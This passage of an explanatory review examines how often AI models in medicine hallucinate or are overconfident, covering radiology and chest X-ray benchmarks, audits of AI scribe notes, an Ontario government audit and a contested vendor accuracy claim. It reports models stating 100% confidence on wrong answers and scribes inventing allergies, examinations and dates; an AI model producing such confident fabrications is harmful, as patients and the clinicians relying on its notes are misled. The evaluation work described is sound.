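Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so most of the remaining gap between the best models and the radiologists comes from models answering cases they should have declined. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models and those with medical training did worst in this respect. They attempted almost every case, were often wrong, and usually stated medium or high confidence, so a hospital that chose a model for its medical label would have been misled.

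These top-scoring models are all older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The CRASH Lab plans to add new models continually and to publish a full paper that classifies the errors. RadLE consists of cases that radiologists find hard, so its error rates would be far too high as estimates for routine chest X-rays.

### Chest X-rays and claims of 100% confidence

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on more ordinary images. It used 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients at one institution, and 153 of the X-rays showed no abnormal finding. The models described each image, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding and proposed possible diagnoses. Every prompt asked for a confidence from 0 to 100%.

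Qwen2-VL, a small open model, gave 89% of its responses a confidence rating of 100%, and 73.6% of those responses contained a hallucination. About two-thirds of all its responses therefore contained a hallucination despite a 100% confidence rating. Its ECE was 0.725, compared with 0.411 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Wang and Li count omissions as hallucinations, so these figures include responses that overlooked a fracture as well as responses that invented a collapsed lung. The 153 normal scans avoid this problem because they had no listed findings to omit. GPT-5.1 reported a nonexistent abnormality in 54% of its responses to these scans, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89%. One of the three prompts probably raised both figures by asking for a differential diagnosis, which calls for a list of possible diseases whatever the image shows.

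Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest ECE of the five models with enough data, 0.113, although 71% of its responses contained errors. These figures can both be correct only if its average confidence was below about 40%, or if the calibration analysis left out many of its wrong responses. The researchers used software to extract confidence scores from the text, and it found too few to include one of the six models. I would not read much into Gemini 3 Flash's low ECE.

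The yes-or-no questions show how a test's design can make a model look more accurate than it is. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT were wrong on about 21% of them, the lowest rates of the six models. But the right answer to 79% of the questions was "yes", and both models nearly always answered "yes". When Wang and Li gave equal weight to findings that were present and absent, the two models scored 52.7% and 50.0%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

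Longer responses were more likely to contain hallucinations. Responses with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, while those without averaged 402. A statistical model that used only length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding stated confidence, question type and scan complexity raised it only to 0.858. Much of this association arose because open-ended questions produced both longer responses and more errors. Among yes-or-no questions, length predicted hallucinations no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.449.

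Another limitation is that software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and the two people who checked a sample of 250 responses were trained in clinical informatics, not radiology.

### From artificial tests to patients

An ordinary exam cannot reveal most of these failures. If every question has a correct option, a model that always answers is never penalized for it, and the exam doesn't show how the model's confidence changes when all the options are wrong. A single score from a conventional test would not have shown that GPT-6 Sol's error rate was 5% on the ordinary part of MetaMedQA and 64% on the special part.

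Researchers choose the proportion of trick questions, though, and it is 20% in MetaMedQA and 100% in the invented-detail experiment. If GPT-6 Sol had the same two error rates in a clinic where 2% of questions had no available answer, it would be wrong about 7% of the time. If 50% had none, it would be wrong about 35% of the time. A hospital should look at the two rates separately and find out how often its own cases lack an essential fact. This may happen often at a patient's first visit, before most tests are back. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports that 21 language models still had limited ability to reason about an initial diagnosis.

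Most of the tests also lack a human comparison. RadLE and the script concordance study included doctors, but we don't know how many busy doctors would notice "serum neurostatin" in a long referral letter, or would pick gallstones when appendicitis was missing from the list. Nearly all the tests require an immediate answer, whereas a doctor who lacked a blood result would order the test or ask the patient another question. Some newer methods let a model ask for more information too, so a wrong guess in a forced-choice test is a poor guide to how such a system would behave.

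## Expert review of generated text: how much is fabricated or unsupported

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a consultation note has no answer key, so someone has to read it and decide which of its statements are supported. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, describes a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread reflects differences in model quality, but how reviewers count can change a rate just as much.

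### How reviewers decide what counts

The reviewers may be doctors, other language models, or both. Doctors often disagree with each other. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect.

Reviewers normally check a consultation note against the recording or transcript, and an answer to a health question against guidelines, research and their own knowledge.

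The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is calculated per sentence or per note. If every note in a batch has 30 sentences and one of them is invented, 3.3% of sentences contain a hallucination, but 100% of notes do. A per-note rate also counts a note with one invented sentence the same as a note with ten.

Most reviews grade an error's severity by its consequences. Asgari and colleagues classed errors as major or minor, and scored the risk of each major error by combining its likelihood with the harm it could do, which they rated on a scale from minor upset to the deaths of several patients. Fox and colleagues call an error critical if it could plausibly change treatment or safety, supporting if it only makes the record worse, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence.

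### Answers to medical questions

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025), the source of the tetracycline example, tested 11 models on seven tasks involving medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. It defines hallucination broadly, including faulty logic as well as false or unsupported statements, if the error could alter a clinical decision.

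Seven of the models were general-purpose and four were specialised for medicine. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. The paper's test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general-purpose model with a medical one.

This is not good evidence that medical training causes hallucinations. The general-purpose group included large commercial systems such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences in size and age may explain much of the gap. The gap was much smaller when Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared MedGemma-27B directly with the general model it came from.

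Asking the models to reason step by step before answering significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of Kim and colleagues' comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 12.4% to under 3%.

Physicians then examined the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. A model makes this kind of error if, for example, it attributes a rash to a drug that the patient started a week after the rash appeared. Facts that appear only once in the training text, which are central to the theory of why base models hallucinate, therefore explain at most about a third of the remaining errors in these tests. Giving the model better reference material would not necessarily fix the reasoning errors.

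In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit in *BMJ Open* in which five chatbots each answered 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field graded the answers, rating 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). ScienceAlert reports that the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions and that none reliably produced an accurate list of references.

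These results don't mean that half of all health answers from chatbots are false, because the researchers designed the prompts to push the models towards misinformation or harmful advice, as Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains. A "problematic" answer is also not necessarily a hallucinated one. The answers date from February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the versions as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, all of which are now old.

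### GPT-4's notes, sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes of mock consultations. Most tested a different prompt or workflow for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, at £5 a note. Two of them checked each note, and a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled their disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
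|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, in the notes | 12,999 | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions, from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations, and false denials of a relevant fact made up another 30%. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where an error can become an instruction to a colleague.

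The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 9 and 24 under an earlier prompt without the extraction step. This experiment produced 28% of all the hallucinations in the study.

This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning helped, but the steps and the model generations were different. Extracting a list of facts adds a stage where the model can lose or distort information, and any error in the list can carry over into the note.

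Other changes helped. A revised prompt told GPT-4 to include all important negative findings and to write "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. These numbers are small, and the researchers revised the prompts against the same consultations, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the starting prompts came from its product.

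### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% seems low, but the notes averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence in a 30-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

About 36% of such notes would therefore contain a hallucination, compared with 14% of 10-sentence notes and 59% of 60-sentence notes.

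The errors are probably not independent. If the software mistranscribes a drug name, it may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan. Poor audio affects a whole consultation, and a poor prompt affects every note written with it. When errors cluster, the same number of hallucinated sentences falls in fewer notes. At a rate of 1.47%, about 15% of 30-sentence notes would be affected if each affected note had three hallucinated sentences, compared with 44% if no note had more than one.

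These figures exclude omissions. The notes in the study left out an average of 3.8 relevant transcript sentences each, so most of them probably had an error, usually a minor one.

### Three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues counted by note and tested products on sale in 2026 instead of a bare model. They did the study at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. They had no scribe of their own to promote, but Composo may gain customers if hospitals worry about errors.

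They ran 142 consultations through three scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of these, 57 were mock British primary care consultations from the collection that Asgari and colleagues also used, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565. Language models did most of the reviewing:

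1. Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error in 11 of the searches and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately compared each proposed error with the full note and transcript. The prompt told them to reject it if rejecting it was at all defensible.
3. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

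Only 618 of the proposed errors were confirmed. They affected 177 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C. The researchers do not treat these rates as a ranking, partly because Scribe A received a transcript while the other two worked from audio.

The six largest groups of errors were:

| Kind of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
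|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific date |
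| Examination that never took place | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation had physical examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be arranged appeared as performed |

Some of the errors could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another note, Scribe B recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. The review graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, though its earlier steps had removed many minor errors.

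Omissions made up 23% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. Between 16% and 31% of the notes therefore had at least one other kind of verified failure, mostly false or unsupported statements. This range is the better one to compare with the 36% calculated from GPT-4's sentence rate, but the two studies used different standards, so we cannot conclude from it that the newer products hallucinate less.

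The errors clustered in some of the notes. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, because several searches could find the same mistake. If these errors had been spread randomly across the notes, about 37% of notes would have had at least one, instead of the 31% that had a verified failure. One note had 18 findings.

The test probably inflated the rate somewhat because none of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes still had a verified failure. The consultations were simulated, and real ones tend to be longer and messier.

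Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which errors the models had upheld. Fox, a physician and the study's lead author, accepted 20 of 21 verified errors. A clinician with no other involvement in the study accepted all 12 in a separate sample. These results suggest that few of the 618 findings were false alarms.

However, the samples also included 13 errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept any error they saw. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so the check cannot distinguish between these explanations.

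### Changing only the reviewer's instruction

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their own strictness had affected the result. They reran Claude Opus 5 on 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, using the same settings and evidence but a lenient instruction. This time they told the model to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

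| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of upheld errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital could read that one scribe makes errors in 28% of notes and another in 97%, when only the reviewer's instructions differed. Even under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

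Neither result is the true error rate. Reviewers given the strict instruction found errors that are hard to defend, while those given the lenient one also found minor errors that a careful doctor might correct. The strict reviewers never upheld an error that the lenient reviewers rejected, so the two groups applied different thresholds but did not contradict each other.

A strict standard also changes which errors appear to be common. In the full study, the models upheld 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements and 25% of the proposed fabrications, but only 6% of the omissions and 4.5% of the plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact was important enough to include, and the models were instructed to reject any proposed error they could reasonably excuse.

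This probably explains why omissions were only 23% of the errors here but 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The results are closer if we count notes instead of errors. Here, 15.4% of notes had an omission, near the 18% that physicians reported in a pilot at the University of California, Davis.

The experiment varied only how the models judged errors that Claude Opus 5 had already proposed. Nobody knows how many errors its 12 searches missed.

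### Whether a reasonable inference is a hallucination

Doctors routinely write conclusions in their notes that they did not say aloud. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that a scribe should be allowed to include such conclusions too. They are in the research group at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software.

Researchers generated notes from 100 consultations and had a language model judge each claim. When they told the judge to flag anything the transcript did not explicitly state, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% with a second version of the judge, which accepted paraphrases and inferences a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, so the new instruction may not explain the whole drop.

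The strict judge flagged some claims as hallucinations even though they would not mislead a doctor. One listed lisinopril for a patient who had mentioned taking Zestril, which is the same drug. Another used "postprandial" for pain that came on after eating.

Diagnoses are harder to judge. In the paper's sample consultation, a man who takes ibuprofen almost every day has burning stomach pain. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux. Vachhani and colleagues count both as supported because the symptoms and treatment point to them. They argue that penalising such inferences could train models to write notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

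The case for the strict standard is that a note should record what this doctor found and decided, not what a typical doctor would have concluded. The doctor in the example may have been considering other causes, but a reader who sees "peptic ulcer disease" in the note will probably assume that a doctor made the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues report that Australia also makes this distinction, treating a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state.

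The sample note also shows how reasonable inference can turn into fabrication. It describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress", which nobody said. The second judge's rules allow such phrases when the vital signs are normal, but the transcript includes none. If the doctor did not make that observation, the note contains an invented examination finding, like those Fox and colleagues found in notes of telephone consultations.

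The same note records the man's smoking history as 15 pack-years (years of smoking multiplied by packs per day), but he had said only that he smoked for about 15 years. The figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should have lung cancer screening.

The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% only weakly supports the lenient judge, because two reviewers can flag similar numbers of different claims. A better rule might accept medical terms for what the patient said, but require the scribe to mark any unspoken diagnosis or finding for the doctor to confirm. That would avoid penalising "lisinopril" without letting the software make clinical decisions unnoticed.

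### Notes written by physicians

An AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without a doctor's error rate for comparison. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared the two on 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024. Suki AI made the scribe, and all the authors had ties to the company. For each visit, a specialist wrote a second note from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians in the relevant specialty then reviewed both notes without knowing which one the AI had written.

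The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The difference is statistically significant, but the physicians' rate was still about two-thirds of the scribe's. The reviewers preferred the scribe's notes overall, by 47% to 39%, even though more of them contained hallucinations, perhaps because they were more thorough and better organised.

It isn't clear what the 20% represents. The physicians may have misheard the recording, or the reviewers may have flagged standard phrases that Vachhani and colleagues would accept. Reviewers recorded only whether a hallucination was present, so the result does not show how many there were or how serious they were. The physicians also had not attended the visits. A doctor who had been in the room might make fewer mistakes, or might add true observations that a reviewer with only the recording would call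 hallucinations.

Other comparisons of AI and human notes have had mixed results. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes a blinded study in which human notes had higher quality scores in all five test cases. In a back pain case, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes scored 20.3.

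Quality scores are a poor substitute for counting errors, though. That study and the one by Palm and colleagues both used a version of the PDQI-9, a 2012 rating scale for clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, researchers at Suki argue that this scale can miss significant errors and omissions in AI notes because it focuses on overall qualities such as organisation and conciseness.

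### True and invented sentences in the same tone

A drafted note presents true and invented facts in the same tone, so its reader gets no confidence signal. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues tested, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but the note recorded "Thumb spica applied". An invented detail can even look more precise than the truth. When a patient said that the pain had started yesterday, Scribe C's note dated it to mid-morning on 9 August 2026.

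These reviews do not report token probabilities or stated confidence, so they cannot show whether the models were less certain about the sentences they invented. Without such a signal, a doctor has to check every sentence. At the rates Asgari and colleagues found, the doctor would read about 68 sentences for each hallucination and about 155 sentences, or just over five notes, for each major one. A doctor could easily stop checking after several clean notes.

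A scribe could indicate when information is missing, as GPT-4 did when prompted to write "unknown". The commercial products sometimes made up a name or sex instead. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products correctly left such gaps unfilled.

For now, the type of content is a better guide to risk than the wording. Fox and colleagues advise doctors to check five things before signing a note:

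- allergies, medications and doses
- any examination findings, especially after a telephone call
- the patient's name and sex, if the record did not supply them
- whether the diagnosis they gave the patient is in the note
- whether tests and prescriptions recorded as done were only proposed

They did not test whether doctors who follow this advice catch more errors, or how many of the 618 a doctor would have noticed without it.

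## Clinical use: hospital pilots, a government audit and reported incidents

In a hospital, the doctor who saw the patient reads the AI scribe's draft, corrects it and signs it, often with the next patient waiting. Evidence from real use gives a rough idea of how often drafts contain errors, but there is much less evidence on how many errors remain after the doctor signs.

### 7,545 drafts at UC Davis

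In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes of real clinic visits. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked each physician to assess ten drafts on each of two days. Most physicians assessed fewer, so the researchers received 356 of a possible 620 assessments, covering 4.7% of the drafts.

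These 356 drafts are not a random sample, because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot and, in practice, decided how many assessments to complete. They had each drafted from 10 to 809 notes with the scribe but assessed a median of 11, so the heaviest users contributed few more assessments than the lightest. Family doctors and general internists supplied 83% of the assessments, so there is little evidence about other specialties.

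The physicians looked for four kinds of problem and scored each from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected.

| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error scored 4 or 5. Errors at this level include an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the same share held across the pilot, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious before review.

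Taylor and colleagues describe the other 94.7% of drafts as free of significant errors, but these include drafts with errors that scored 3, such as a false statement that the patient was on methadone. Only 68% of the drafts had no errors that scored above zero.

The 11.5% hallucination rate depends on a narrow definition that excludes "accidental inclusion", which means real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. That category would presumably cover a spouse's anxiety medication that appeared in the patient's note, a false statement that many reviewers would call a hallucination. The share of drafts with either type of error is between 11.5% and 20.8%, depending on how many had both. The table also leaves out errors that scored zero, and one of the paper's examples of these is advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

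About 22% of the hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with 11% of the omissions, although the UC Davis counts are small. Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4's notes.

### Physicians as judges of their own drafts

A physician who was in the room can recognise a true finding that nobody said aloud, which a reviewer with only the recording might mark as invented. But the UC Davis physicians assessed the drafts from memory, half of them more than 3.9 hours after the visit and a quarter more than 21 hours after. A doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned weight loss won't notice that the draft leaves it out. The question about omissions adds to this problem because it covered only what the doctor would have included, which excludes any fact the doctor would also have forgotten to write down.

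The same person also judged how dangerous each error was. The treating doctor already knows the right dose and may see a wrong one as an obvious slip, but a colleague who reads the note six months later doesn't know what the dose should have been. Doctors who volunteer to try a new product may be more forgiving of it, though they could also be more attentive. Most of these biases would make errors look rarer or milder than they were, but the study gives no way to measure by how much.

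Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, led an independent 2025 study of five scribes. It found an average of three errors per case that could have caused at least moderate harm, according to The Hospitalist. The UC Davis physicians reported a far lower rate, with 59 errors scoring 3 or more, or about one for every six drafts. The products and cases differed, and Fox and colleagues' experiment showed how much the reviewer's standard alone can change an error rate, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

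The vendor's editing data offer a partial check because they come from software rather than doctors' opinions. Across 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. That is not alarming in itself, because more than two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problem. The spread between physicians is more striking, with averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor who changes 2% of the words may have excellent drafts or may barely read them.

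The amount of editing also depends on things other than safety. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect score, yet the median share of words changed was 34.4% in the 21 notes from that specialty with editing data. Much of the rewriting probably concerned style, or content that the safety questions did not cover. The data also do not show whether physicians corrected the serious errors in the 19 drafts.

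### Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians

The UC Davis pilot had no notes from doctors working without the scribe. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared notes by AI scribes and clinicians in a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, using actors as patients. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them.

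The scores, out of 50, appear in Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report.

| Visit | Sound | Clinicians | Scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Both speakers in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | No noise, mask or accent reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
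| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The back pain visit, whose scores HealthDay highlighted, accounts for more than half of the total gap. Without it, the scribes scored about five points lower than the clinicians on average. The gaps in the two visits with accents were not statistically significant. But the scribes also did worse on the heart failure visit, so poor sound does not explain the whole gap.

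Across the five visits, the scribes scored 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale for freedom from hallucination. The score is an impression of each note rather than a count of false statements, so it cannot be converted into an error rate.

The clinicians had an easier task than doctors in a clinic, because they wrote their notes without the constraints of real practice. The researchers' contracts also prevented them from reporting results for named products. The best of the 11 may have been much better than the average.

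Unlike the Veterans study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, found that the scribe's notes scored higher than the clinicians'. Assessors compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment, and the scribe's averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The results may differ because these clinicians were writing under their usual workload, while those in the Veterans study had time to be thorough.

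Even there, the scribe scored slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Higher scores for thoroughness and organisation made up the difference. With only 18 pairs, the 0.17 gap could easily be due to chance, but a hospital that looked only at the total score would have missed it.

### Ontario's 20 approved vendors

Health-care providers in Ontario can buy scribes from 20 vendors that Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, has approved. Before approving them, the agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), reviewed the evaluators' comments and found problems with all 20 vendors' notes:

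- Nine scribes fabricated content, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Some notes stated "no masses found", although the recordings contained no such finding.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six of these did so in both. That implies 23 faulty notes out of 40.

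Accuracy had little influence on which vendors won approval. It counted for 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points overall but had no minimum to meet for accuracy at this stage, so a vendor that scored zero for it could still have passed. The auditor recommended giving accuracy more weight. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave accuracy enough weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

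Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose while the province was testing the scribes, "not actually in operational use with doctors" (Global News, quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). The audit does not document an error in a real patient's record. However, Supply Ontario approved all 20 vendors after these tests, and the auditor reports no later test in which they did better. Provincial guidance tells doctors to check each note, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had.

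Two conversations can prove that a scribe is capable of a certain error, but they say almost nothing about how often it makes it. If a scribe fabricates something in a share $p$ of its notes, and the two notes are independent, the chance that at least one of them contains a fabrication is

$$1-(1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.26$, this is about 0.45. We would therefore expect nine failures out of 20 if every scribe fabricated something in about a quarter of its notes, but also if nine scribes always did so and 11 never did. Every vendor received the same recordings, so one mumbled drug name could explain why 12 scribes recorded the wrong drug.

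A test that finds no fabrications is just as hard to interpret. A scribe that fabricates something in 78% of its notes would still have about a 5% chance of producing two clean notes. To show with 95% confidence that the fabrication rate is below 5%, a vendor would need 59 clean notes in a row.

The test results may even overstate how well the vendors' products perform. The vendors generated the notes on their own premises and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditor points out that a vendor could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best version.

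Another Canadian evaluation, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, was more favourable. It rated the notes of six primary care scribes as good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Accuracy was lower for conversations with several speakers and for complex conditions, so a buyer would learn more from recordings of these harder cases than from two routine visits.

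### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Hospitals that do not run their own tests have to rely on vendors' figures. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

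In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that a state investigation had found Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate" and that they may have deceived hospitals. No court made this finding. The case ended in a settlement in which Pieces denied violating the state's consumer protection law (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the settlement.

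The five-year settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The settlement did not establish the true rate or show that a hallucination had harmed a patient. The allegation concerned advertising, and the Attorney General described a risk to the public interest.

The requirement to explain the figure is sensible, because "1 in 100,000" means little without a unit. A rate per sentence could be dozens of times lower than a rate per summary. The UC Davis physicians found a hallucination with a harm score of 4 or 5 in nine of 356 drafts, or 2.5%, about 2,500 times the advertised figure. The products, tasks and definitions all differ, so this does not prove Pieces wrong, but for both figures to be right, the definitions would have to account for much of the gap.

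Such a low rate is also very hard to verify. A hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, the checking would take 25,000 hours.

The Ontario audit describes a different kind of incident, a privacy breach. In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded patient information during a hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The breach was reported to the province's privacy commissioner that December. The auditor does not suggest that the notes were false, and accurate notes would have caused the same breach.

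The lack of a documented injury in these cases is weak evidence of safety. If a scribe records a false allergy, a doctor might choose a less effective drug two years later, and nobody would have a reason to trace that decision back to the scribe.

### What users report

Surveys can reveal errors that nobody reports to a regulator. Between September and December 2024, Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people about their use of AI tools, and 70 gave complete responses. The paper's summary reports that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and that 84.7% thought these could harm patients.

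Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents must have skipped the questions. The paper's detailed results report only 37 people who had encountered hallucinations. In another question, 59 people rated the impact of hallucinations from 1 (none) to 5 (very high), and 50 of them (84.7%) chose 2 or more. If the paper's 84.7% comes from this question, it includes 22 people who rated the impact as low.

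The paper calls this a survey of clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians. Another 29 were medical researchers or scientists, and 15 were data scientists or analysts. Participants mentioned hallucinations most often in literature reviews, with 38 mentions, compared with 15 for diagnosis and four for summaries of patient records. The results therefore reflect research work at least as much as patient care.

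People who choose to answer an online survey about hallucinations are also more likely to have encountered one. Even with a representative sample, this question could not have produced an error rate. A user who notices a hallucination in just 1% of answers has a 92% chance of having noticed at least one after 250 answers, and forty of the respondents used these tools every day.

The survey is more useful for showing how people respond to errors. Fifty-one respondents said they checked answers against other sources, while only 12 said they consulted colleagues. Twenty-four named overconfidence in AI responses as a cause of hallucinations, and five proposed confidence scores as a safeguard. The checking is self-reported, however, and respondents may check less than they say, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily.

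### The records that hospitals would need

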